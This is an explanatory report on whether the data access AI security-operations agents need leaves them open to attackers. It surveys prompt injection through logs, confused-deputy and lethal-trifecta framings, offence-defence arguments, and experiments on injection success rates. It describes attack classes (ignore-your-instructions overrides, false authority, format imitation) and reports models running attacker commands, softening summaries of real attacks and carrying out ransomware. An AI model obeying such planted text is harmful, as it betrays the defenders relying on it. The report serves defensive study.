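# Does the access that AI cyber defenders need put them at a disadvantage against attackers?

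## What a defender's AI agent needs and what an attacker's agent can do without

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers, and detecting and removing the ones who get in. In larger organisations, a team called a security operations centre (SOC) watches the systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Many of the alerts raised by monitoring software are false alarms, so the team spends much of its day on triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and what to do first. Microsoft, which sells an AI agent for triage, describes analysts who spend "disproportionate time filtering noise" while they miss high-risk activity.

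Other defenders look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, by reviewing source code or arranging a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in the US standards institute's guide to security testing, list finding vulnerabilities and checking compliance with a policy as typical purposes of such work. A penetration tester often starts from the same position as a criminal, so tests of AI in this role are also evidence of what attackers can do with it.

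Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do part of all these jobs. A model on its own takes in and produces text. An LLM agent is a model connected to tools, so it can read data and take actions over several steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools and data sources, a memory, and some way of planning.

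*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes how an agent's parts work together. The agent keeps a growing text, its context, which starts with the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools and the user's request. The agent passes the whole context to the model, which produces either a tool call or a final answer. If the model produces a tool call, the agent makes the call, adds the result to the context and passes the whole context to the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

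### Why a model can take data for an order

When a search tool fetches a web page, the page enters the same context as the user's request, and the model bases its next action on all of it. Ordinary programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels, whereas agents have a single memory with textual separators, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers.

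Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in data that an LLM will read, written to mislead the model or pass for an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a chatbot into saying what its maker forbids. He writes that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor that doesn't concern them.

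Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which parts of a query are commands and which are data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes an even older weakness in the telephone network, where callers could whistle control signals down the line. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. David C doubts that a similar fix is possible for LLMs. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process corresponds to "command" or "data".

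Developers label the user's words and a tool's output differently in the context, and they train models to respect the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well this works. They wrapped identical text in different labels and trained a classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. When they then gave the model text that was written in a user's style but labelled as tool output, the classifier still mostly identified it as the user's. The models they studied sorted text by its style, which an attacker controls. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents as both security tools and targets, calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

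Kim and colleagues add a case in which a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a guide that an attacker wrote. The agent installs the attacker's software by doing exactly what the user asked, without any hidden instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not help much here, because the task was to act on the data. False evidence causes the same problem for human analysts.

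### One web request, seen from both sides

When an outsider sends a company's public web server a request that probes for a flaw, the server logs it. The company's software fills in some of the log entry, such as the time, but the outsider chooses the rest, including the page address, the text identifying the browser, the contents of any form and any username tried at the login page. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies this situation and assumes an attacker with no credentials, no foothold in the internal network and no way to alter the logs afterwards. The attacker needs none of these because the company records hostile traffic on purpose, which puts the attacker's text in front of the company's analysts.

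When a detection rule raises an alert, the defender's agent needs read access to the company's security records so it can read the alert and the log entries behind it. Each entry contains some text written by the logging software and some supplied by an outsider.

The agent next looks up related facts, such as whether anyone logged in from the same network address an hour later, and whether the machine is a test machine or the one that holds the customer records. It needs access to the directory of accounts, the inventory of machines and the recent activity of both to do this. The company's own systems generated most of this material, so the outsider has less influence over it. But it is confidential, and it is now in the agent's context alongside text the outsider wrote.

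The agent then gives a verdict or takes an action. Microsoft's documentation lists the permissions one commercial product needs for this. For alerts about cloud systems and user identities, the agent can read basic security data and manage alerts. For emails that staff report as suspicious, it can also read the emails themselves. None of the listed permissions would let it disconnect a machine or disable an account. The agent leaves an incident open for a human analyst if it judges the alert real, and closes the alert if it judges it false. So if it marks a real attack as harmless, which is the error an intruder would want, it also removes the alert from the analysts' queue, although it files an explanation that someone could check later.

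Other agents hold more access. Microsoft's agent for insider-risk alerts, which concern the organisation's own staff, runs under the identity of the administrator who turned it on and reads the contents of the files involved. An agent that contained attacks by itself would need the power to cut off machines and accounts. Permission to read sensitive data or take powerful actions, which ordinary users and outsiders lack, is called privileged access. A misled agent can do damage with very little privileged access. Pandey and Bhujang studied a model with no tools and argue that a wrong label or a softened summary is enough to delay the response to an intrusion. How often prompt injections succeeded in their tests varied enormously with the task.

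An attacker's agent targeting the same server has the server's address, an internet connection, and whatever scanning and programming tools its operator has installed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that malicious actors already build models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tooling. The agent sends requests and reads the replies, and it doesn't need the company's permission for any of this. But it has no logs, directory or inventory, so it usually has to infer from the server's outward behaviour what the defender can look up. The defender can also arrange white-box access, meaning it can see a system's source code and configuration directly, which an outsider normally cannot do.

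The attacker's agent also reads untrusted text. The company wrote every page, error message and file name the agent gets back, or could have written it to target such an agent. If the agent breaks in, it reads more of the company's text, and by then it may hold stolen passwords and a foothold that are valuable to its operator. Two of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' review describe attacks on hacking agents. The two agents differ more clearly in what they can reach when something goes wrong. An operator can run the attacking agent on a rented machine with nothing of value on it, but the company can investigate its own accounts only from a machine that has access to them.

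### How exposure varies with the job

Alert triage is only one defensive job, and a comparison with two kinds of code review shows how much depends on the choice.

| Job | Who wrote what the agent reads | Company data the job calls for | Powers the job calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one's own code | Mostly staff, plus the authors of any outside libraries | The source code, sometimes configuration | Reading; running tests to confirm a flaw |
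| Reviewing third-party code | Outsiders, any of whom may be hostile | Little or none | Reading; often running the code |
| Triaging alerts | Company systems and attackers, within the same entry | Logs, accounts, machines, sometimes email | Changing or closing alerts; in some designs, containing an attack |

An agent that reviews the company's own code sees valuable secrets but reads little that hostile authors have written. The exception is code that staff have copied in from elsewhere, which can make up a large part of modern software.

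Reviewing third-party code is the opposite case. The code's author may be the attacker the review is meant to catch, but the review needs almost nothing that belongs to the company. An engineer could run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or company files. Many developers instead run a coding agent on their everyday computer, and some let it approve its own commands. The AI Now Institute turned two agents running with that setting against their users in July 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Much of the risk in this job therefore comes from where people run the agent.

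It is harder to see which access to remove from an agent that does triage, because the hostile text is the evidence and an analyst has to compare it with confidential records.

### Two ways of describing the danger

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker hides an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Willison reports that vendors usually fix such holes by closing the outward channel. These channels are easy to overlook, since data can leave through a request to a web service, an image the agent loads, or a link the user clicks.

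A triage agent has the first two by the nature of its work. The outward channel depends more on design, since an agent might query an outside service about a suspicious address or might have no internet connection at all. Removing the channel protects the data but not the agent's verdict, because an attacker who wants a real alert closed does not need to get anything out. For defenders, a wrongly closed alert matters at least as much as stolen data.

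An older idea covers both kinds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory, which held usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user, who didn't have permission to write to the billing file, named it anyway, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing data.

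According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted output in a file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, which they could do only if they had the right to write to it themselves.

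The national agencies' guidance describes the same pattern in AI agents and gives a hypothetical example from cyber defence. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

David C argues that the confused deputy analogy understates the problem with LLMs, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the proper authority to each. In an LLM agent, every part of the context can influence the next action, and a programmer has no line of code at which to record on whose behalf the agent is acting.

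David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is sensible advice for an assistant that reads email. Applied literally to the web request above, though, the rule would leave the triage agent with the privileges of an anonymous stranger, so it could read the log entry but not look anything up.

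### What the thesis has to show

The AI Now Institute holds that using agents to find vulnerabilities or vet untrusted sources opens new ways to attack the user, and that no change to the model will fix this. A stronger thesis is that AI agents favour attackers because of the access defenders must give them. This disadvantage would be structural, meaning that it comes from the defender's role itself and remains when both sides have equally good models and competent engineers. A company that hastily gives its agent an administrator's password has a serious problem, but not a structural one, since a better engineer would remove it. The thesis depends on three claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

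Necessity is the claim that defenders' agents must have the access and the exposure. The usual remedy for excess access is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its present task requires. Microsoft recommends it for the triage agent. The necessity claim is about the access that remains after engineers have applied least privilege. It also requires that the same agent must have both access and exposure. If a company can have one agent read the attacker's words and give the access to another, with only something narrow and harmless passing between them, then no single agent needs both, even though the job does. The claim may be true of triage but false of reviewing third-party code.

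One-sidedness is the claim that attackers' agents have no equivalent weakness. If "equivalent" means the same flaw, the claim is hard to defend, because an attacker's agent runs on the same kind of model and reads text that the defender controls. Supporters can reply that we should compare losses instead. The operator of a misled attacking agent may lose an afternoon and a rented machine, while a company whose defending agent is misled may lose its customer records. How much the attacker can lose depends on what the agent is carrying and on whether defenders write anything for it to read.

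The last claim, net cost, is that the access does defenders more harm than good. Defenders grant it because an agent with the logs, source code and account records can find things that an outsider has to guess at. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) judged that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and warned that combining autonomy, tools and privileges exposes them to prompt injection and data compromise. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the agent is compared with. An agent that an attacker can sometimes mislead may still be better than a tired team that never gets to half its alerts, but worse than the same agent with fewer permissions.

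## Arguments about whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Whether an agent's access hurts defenders more than it helps them is part of an older debate about which side has the easier job in computer security. Scholars call this the offence-defence balance, a term from military studies. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, defines it as the relative advantage of attacking over defending, judged mainly by the resources each side needs to succeed. The balance depends on who the opponents are. A criminal gang, for example, may have the advantage over a town council but not over Google.

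According to the summary in Murphy and Stone's *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if overall investment is low and the defender benefits once it is high. An attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't found and fixed, and at first the defender is unlikely to have found the same flaws as the attacker. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps looking can in principle find them all.

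Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of the other. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That comes to 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. So a tool that raised both sides from 10% to 50% would help attackers, even though it improved both equally. The two sides may also differ in skill or information. If the attacker finds 50% of the flaws and the defender, who has the source code, finds 80%, the attacker is left with an average of 10 usable flaws instead of 25.

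Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing, and that new features and some fixes introduce new flaws. Withers goes further and calls the supply of flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible" as long as people build software the way they do now. If that is right, both sides stay at the low end of the curve, where better tools help the attacker. AI could increase or reduce the supply of flaws. Lohn (2025), whom Murphy and Stone also summarise, expects AI to produce more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect, but also to help defenders design products with fewer flaws.

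### Advantages that do not depend on the defender's access

Much of the case that AI favours attackers does not depend on how much access defenders give their AI agents. For example, attackers can tolerate failure better than defenders can. An attacker whose tool fails can usually run it again or try another target. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the defender's position, where a false alarm can interrupt normal business and a single missed attack can defeat the whole defence. People also have to check a machine-written fix before they install it. A model that is right most of the time is therefore useful to attackers sooner than to defenders.

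Withers adds that some attackers don't care who else they hurt. In 2017, Russia aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukrainian businesses, but it spread around the world and did over $10 billion of damage. That attack didn't involve AI, but an attacker with the same attitude could release an unreliable autonomous weapon that a more careful attacker would hold back. The argument is weaker for spies who need to stay hidden, because a failure can give them away. It should also weaken as models become more reliable.

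Withers's second argument is that the cost of running AI models favours attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can run it everywhere. The strongest AI models cost money each time they run, and they do better the longer they run. A defender who wants that quality of search across the whole attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to get in through, pays in proportion to its size, while an attacker can pay to search just a small part. Withers notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that developers still launch their best models at tens of dollars per million tokens of output. The argument holds only if the best results keep requiring heavy spending.

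Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, reports that models can find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars". Song treats this as bad news for defenders, but by Withers's reasoning it should help them, because they can then afford to check everything. Both can be right if finding flaws becomes cheap but fixing them doesn't. Software makers can also search for flaws once on behalf of all their customers. Murphy and Stone accept that some of the big technology companies' spending protects the firms that use their products, but many of those firms also run their own software, which nobody else will check.

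Fixing flaws is slow for reasons that have little to do with finding them. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a fix. Staff have to test it, resolve conflicts with other software, roll it out and confirm that it worked. Some old systems never get it. Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. Withers says attackers typically need days or weeks to work backwards from a fix to an attack, and expects AI to shorten this. Defenders could respond by installing fixes automatically, but a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 showed how much disruption that can cause. In the example above, suppose the defender finds 80 of the 100 flaws but has fixed only 40. An attacker who finds half of all flaws can then use 30 of the 60 left unfixed, more than when the two sides were equally good at searching.

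The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues more generally that attackers can find flaws, build attacks and deceive staff in fewer steps and less time. Defenders' tasks, such as monitoring, checking alerts and installing fixes, are harder to shorten because they require coordination between teams and care not to break anything.

*Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, focuses on the number of attacks. It says most defences rely on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that few people have the skill for a sophisticated attack and that they will spend their time on valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from experts because they have more valuable targets. If models supply the expertise, many more organisations become potential targets, and alerts arrive faster than human analysts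 can handle them. In September 2025 Withers thought a fully autonomous hacker was still speculative, but *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that a language model had carried out an entire ransomware operation by July 2026.

Happe and colleagues also describe how a surge in security reports affected cURL, a free networking tool on billions of devices. Its maintainers used to find about 15% of these reports valid. In 2025 a flood of AI-written reports brought this down to 5%, and in early 2026 the maintainers stopped paying rewards. The reports then got much better, but this did not ease the burden of checking them, and the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. None of this was an attack, but it shows the same imbalance, because a report produced in seconds can take hours to check. The maintainers have since started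 using AI tools themselves.

Murphy and Stone focus mostly on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install fixes. They cite a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such neglect can be a reasonable bet if a firm isn't worth attacking. According to Guo and colleagues, an attack is worthwhile when p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V the value of the target and C the cost of the attack. A one-in-ten chance at something worth $20,000 justifies spending up to $2,000, which buys little of an expert's time but could run a model for a long time. As C falls, it becomes worthwhile to attack firms that previously weren't worth the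 expense.

Guo and colleagues extend the algebra by assuming that, in the early years, an extra dollar spent on attack changes p by more than an extra dollar spent on defence. They conclude that attacks will succeed more often as both sides spend more. This follows almost directly from the assumption, which they base on the other asymmetries in their paper, so the model states the argument neatly but adds no new evidence.

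Not all of these advantages are structural, meaning that they would remain even if both sides had equal models and competent engineers. Defenders' lower tolerance of failure probably is structural, because a company has a business to keep running and an intruder doesn't. The weakness of trailing-edge organisations mostly isn't, because good engineers with a budget would fix it, but it may still account for much of the damage because there are so many of these organisations.

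### How much of the case rests on access

Withers makes the access argument in one paragraph of the discussion of reliability, comparing automated defence to an immune system that attacks its own body. A company might let an AI system cut off parts of the network or restrict accounts when it detects something suspicious. An attacker who could manipulate the system could then use it to lock out the company's own defenders, and the more authority the system has, the more useful it is to that attacker. Making an administrator's account look compromised might be enough, without smuggling in an instruction.

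Other publications give the argument a similar amount of space. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists three new kinds of AI-enabled attack in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), and two of them target defenders' AI. In one, an attacker uses prompts to make the defensive system reveal confidential information or even work against its owner. In the other, altered data causes the system to give wrong answers that expose parts of the network. The National Academies warn briefly that adversaries could exploit automated decisions. Happe and colleagues expect defensive AI to restore the balance eventually, but say that prompt injection complicates this.

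| Argument for attackers | Made by | Would it survive if defenders' agents had no privileged access? |
|---|---|---|
| They need one way in, and defenders must cover all of them | National Academies, Withers | Yes |
| They can afford to fail | Withers, Guo and colleagues | Yes, though a defender's mistakes would do less damage |
| They pay to search only part of the attack surface | Withers | Yes |
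| Defenders install fixes slowly | Guo and colleagues, Song | Yes |
| Cheap attacks overwhelm the people who check alerts | Irregular | Yes |
| Many organisations have old systems and few staff | Murphy and Stone | Yes |
| They can turn a defender's agent against its owner | Withers, CSIS, Happe and colleagues | Mostly no, though they could still mislead it |

Six of the seven arguments would still hold. That count doesn't show how much each argument matters, and none of these authors estimates it. But Guo and colleagues forecast a short-term advantage for attackers without relying on access. Their reasons are that attackers can reuse defensive tools, that the two sides face different costs and tolerances, and that AI makes attacks cheaper. They discuss prompt injection separately, as a risk to any system built around a language model.

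Someone could reject the access argument and still expect attackers to have the advantage. A forecast that attackers will do well is not evidence that defenders' access is the reason, and people who cite such forecasts to support the access argument are relying on other arguments.

Access interacts with two of the other factors, though. The wider an agent's permissions, the more damage its ordinary mistakes can do, even with no attacker involved. Companies also want AI to do triage largely because they receive so many alerts. Attacks that take little effort to launch push defenders to hand more of the reading to agents, including some text that attackers wrote.

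### What defenders can do that attackers cannot

The main argument that AI favours defenders is also based on their access to their own systems. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously looks for flaws, fixes them, watches for intruders and responds to attacks, all using one shared and constantly updated picture of the organisation's systems. How well this works depends on how much of their own infrastructure defenders can see. Attackers would find that view hard to copy, so the National Academies see a possible "structural advantage" for defenders. However, the shared picture would be valuable to attackers if they stole it, and the National Academies say that defenders will have to secure the AI systems themselves, since agents and the connections between their data give attackers new targets.

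AI may also shrink defenders' lead in information. Guo and colleagues expect models to get better at reasoning from partial information, and cite work in which models recover much of a program's structure from the version that customers receive. Happe and colleagues say that models can convert finished programs back into source code. Keeping its code secret may therefore protect a company less than it used to. But an outsider can't reconstruct the company's login records or list of machines by studying a program. Defenders' lead will therefore probably last longer in detecting intruders than in finding flaws, although detecting intruders is also where their agents read the most hostile text.

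Defenders can also remove a flaw permanently from the systems where they install the fix, which forces attackers to find another. Irregular is pessimistic about volume, but it thinks the race favours whichever side accumulates structural improvements, because each layer of defence reduces what further attacking effort can achieve. Some improvements remove whole classes of flaw. Programming languages can rule out certain memory errors, and formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. The difficulty has been the amount of labour required. Guo and colleagues note that the proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took tens of person-years, and that people have to rewrite such proofs when the software changes. They expect AI to automate more of this work.

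A defender also decides how the system is laid out. Irregular recommends separating privileges so that an attacker who gets into one part of the system can't reach everything else. This limits the damage from a hijacked agent just as it does from a stolen password, so it is one of the few measures that help with the problems raised by nearly every argument in the table.

Withers also argues that defenders benefit from speed and scale, because their systems can examine billions of events around the clock. Defenders can share information about threats more openly than criminals can share their methods. Guo and colleagues point out that large organisations have more computing power than most individual attackers. Developers can also give defenders new models first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms with early access to a model through Project Glasswing more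 than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

Early access to a model differs from an agent's access to a company's systems, and the advantage it gives defenders lasts only until attackers get a similar model. Defenders can also get much of the benefit of inside knowledge with little exposure, for example by having an agent review the company's own source code. The arguments for and against access conflict most directly in triage.

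### Why the forecasts turn on timing

Guo and colleagues based their forecast on a systematic review. They divided attacks and defences into stages, collected research papers and reports of real use for each, and rated AI's effect on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, research papers only, early real-world use, and large-scale real-world use. They gave the top rating to attacks on people, such as phishing and voice fraud, and to the last stage of attacks on systems, where intruders steal data or cause disruption. They rated most earlier stages as early real-world use.

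Defenders had also begun using AI in practice to test systems for flaws and detect attacks. The reviewers found the use of AI to analyse flaws after their discovery only in research papers, and they found no work on using it to install fixes. They concluded that AI had so far influenced defence less than offence.

The ratings measure where people have used AI, not who has gained from it. They also depend on what gets published. Guo and colleagues say that most reports of attacks describe the damage but not how the attackers did it, which makes AI's part in the individual steps hard to see. The ratings also became outdated quickly. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the best model in Guo and colleagues' tables solved about 22%, while Withers reports that by May 2025 a newer model solved about 55%.

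More recent reports mostly make a similar forecast. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term but say it could strengthen defence in the longer term, given sustained investment. Their publication is a rapid expert consultation and makes no formal findings or recommendations. Happe and colleagues also think attackers gain in the short term. CSIS argues that AI can transform American defences if government and industry deploy it quickly. Until they do, it expects severe vulnerability, because attackers could move faster than defenders who rely on old procedures. It adds that the strongest results for defensive AI still come from controlled settings and pilots.

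Withers reverses the order of the periods, arguing that AI has helped defenders on balance so far but that rising costs, full automation and unreliable models could change that. Withers gives the pessimistic case more space because it would matter more if true, and says that the evidence for it isn't necessarily stronger. Nobody has settled the disagreement by measuring the balance, and the National Academies say there is no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence, or to track how this changes.

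Most of these authors think a lot depends on how fast defenders adopt AI, but if the access argument is right, adopting it quickly is also risky. CSIS wants AI deeply embedded in defences and every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, within months if possible. Withers cites Jacquelyn Schneider's "capability-vulnerability paradox", in which a technology that makes an organisation more effective can also become its weak point, especially while the organisation is still adapting. A company that installs agents in a hurry is likely to give them more permissions than they need, because working out the smallest sufficient set takes time. If it waits, it has to face faster attackers using its old procedures for defence.

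### When an agent is worth its risk

As a simple rule, an agent is worth deploying at a company if the losses it prevents are greater than the chance that someone hijacks it multiplied by the damage its permissions allow. The figures below are invented and leave out the cost of running the agent.

Suppose a company without an agent expects to lose $1 million a year to intrusions, and any agent it deploys has a 10% chance of being hijacked during the year. The company considers three designs.

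| Design | Losses prevented | Damage if hijacked | Expected cost of hijacking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: reads all records and can disable accounts and machines | $400,000 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | −$100,000 |
| Middle: reads logs and account records, and recommends actions to staff | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Narrow: reads only the text of alerts | $50,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

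The middle agent is worth deploying and the broad one isn't, although both are equally easy to hijack. Unlike the broad agent, the middle one can't disable accounts and machines and has access to fewer records, which gives up $100,000 of protection but removes $400,000 of expected damage. Switching to the narrow agent would give up another $250,000 of protection to remove only $80,000 of expected damage, so the company should choose the middle design. Even the narrow agent can do harm, because an attacker could persuade it to dismiss a real alert.

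Now suppose attackers get AI too, and the company's expected losses from intrusions rise to $1.8 million. If the middle agent still prevents 30% of those losses, it saves $540,000 and adds $100,000 in expected losses from hijacking, for a net benefit of $440,000. The company should therefore keep the agent. But attackers have still gained more from AI than the company has, because its total expected loss is now $1.36 million, up from $1 million before either side had AI.

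Access doesn't cause that gain, since the company would still expect to lose $1.26 million if nobody could ever hijack the agent. Whether an agent's access does more harm than good depends on comparing having the agent with not having it. The offence-defence balance compares a world where both sides have AI with one where neither does, so the two comparisons can give opposite answers. The broad agent also becomes better than no agent, because with more intrusions to prevent it would save $720,000 against the same $500,000 risk. A company under pressure could reasonably prefer it to no agent, but choosing it would still be a mistake if the middle design was available.

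The 10% is the weakest figure in the example. If attackers make 100 attempts a year, it implies that about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If one in a hundred succeeded instead, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 63%. The middle agent's expected hijacking cost would then be about $630,000, more than the $540,000 it saves. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same trick may keep failing or keep working. But a success rate that looks small in a test of single attempts can still be too high for an agent that reads attackers' text all day.

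## Experiments on AI analysts that read attacker-written data

Whether an agent is worth its risk depends heavily on how often an attacker can mislead it. Researchers measure this in a laboratory by planting text in logs or alerts, giving these to a model and counting how often the attacker gets the intended result. The share of attempts that succeed is the injection success rate. Published rates for models reading logs range from 0% to 100%, so a rate means little without the test conditions.

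### Planted text in artificial logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested attacks in which a stranger's requests to a company's public server end up in its logs. The attacker knows that an LLM will read the logs but doesn't know what instructions the developers gave it. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, either summarised a log entry, recommended a response to it, or labelled it as benign, suspicious or malicious.

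Each condition used 200 artificial log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to run database commands through a web form, and 80 recorded ordinary traffic. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in one field of every attack entry and left the ordinary entries unchanged.

The researchers wrote four classes of text. Crude overrides tell the model to ignore its instructions. False claims of authority are worded as if they came from the company's own security staff. Imitations copy the format of the surrounding system so that the model mistakes the attacker's words for part of it. The fourth class makes an order look like encoded data.

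There were also four levels of protection. At the lowest, the model received the raw fields with no warning. The second level marked every field as untrusted data. The third added a keyword filter to this, and the fourth instead restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. Combining the four classes, four levels and three jobs gives 48 conditions.

Crude overrides never made the model label an attack as benign, at any level of protection, but they succeeded up to 15% of the time on the other jobs. Orders that looked like encoded data always failed. The other two classes succeeded much more often.

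| Job and class of text | No protection | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with keyword filter | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling: imitation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
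| Recommendation: imitation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four classes and three jobs | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The margin of error on the main figures is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the rise from 15% to 33% in the first row probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang argue that restricting the answers comes too late, because the model has already read the false claim and given it weight.

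When imitations misled the model in the unprotected summaries, the failure would have been hard to notice, because the researchers' check found no explicit benign labels. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. False claims of authority did produce an explicit benign label in 7% of unprotected summaries, but software that only looked for wrong labels would still have missed nearly all the successful attacks on the summaries.

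The fall in the average from 26.6% to 11.8% overstates the protection against a sensible attacker, who would soon drop the two classes that hardly ever work. Over the two effective classes alone, the average falls from about 50% to about 24%.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from the findings of earlier injection research on older models. It predicted that crude overrides would fool an unprotected labeller 92% of the time, but the actual rate with GPT-4o mini was 0%. GPT-4o mini is itself a small model from 2024, so the 68% and 96% could be just as far off for a model of late 2026.

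The logs were artificial too. Real logging software cuts off long fields and reformats others, which might help or hinder an attacker. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the hacking conference DEF CON 34, Seymour traces planted text through a large company's real log system to see which fields still contain it when an agent reads them.

Two other limits matter to the argument about access. The model had no tools and no company records, so the experiment can't show whether access makes the problem worse. A model with a staff directory might even have checked the false claims of authority against it. The attacker also couldn't learn from failures, because Pandey and Bhujang fixed all the texts in advance.

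### Other models that read logs

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on three production models. Of the 12,847 log entries, 2,569 contained planted text meant to hide an attack, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without protection, the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. A variant designed to get past input filters succeeded 76.4% of the time. When the researchers combined filters, firmer instructions and checks on the output, 8.4% of attempts still succeeded.

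That unprotected average is about three times Pandey and Bhujang's. The two tests used different texts and had different aims, so it's hard to say what explains the gap. With protection, the results are much closer, at roughly one attempt in ten.

An attack is also much less likely to work when the model reads more log entries at once. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, five small open models summarised logs containing one poisoned entry, written to insert a false contact address into the summary. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall, but in 60.4% of runs where the model summarised only ten entries. With 50 entries, it never succeeded, although the poisoned entry reached the model in every run.

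This is a problem for triage, where the software has to pick out the few entries relevant to an alert. In the same experiment, attacks on the most resistant model, Phi-3 Mini, succeeded in only 2.4% of runs, but the project suggests that a model may resist because it is worse at following any instructions, including its owner's.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging assistants that read a company's cloud logs to find out why something broke and can run commands to fix it. The attacker doesn't need an account with special rights, only a way to cause an error that the company's software will log. Shah wrote 32 attacks and ran each five times on every model, for 160 trials per model. The test system intercepted every command before it could do anything.

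Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in a little over half, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Attacks that looked routine often succeeded where blatant ones failed. For example, GPT-4o refused one blatant attack all five times and obeyed a disguised one all five times. When Shah told the models to investigate but not to fix anything, every model except Llama ran the command in under 2% of trials.

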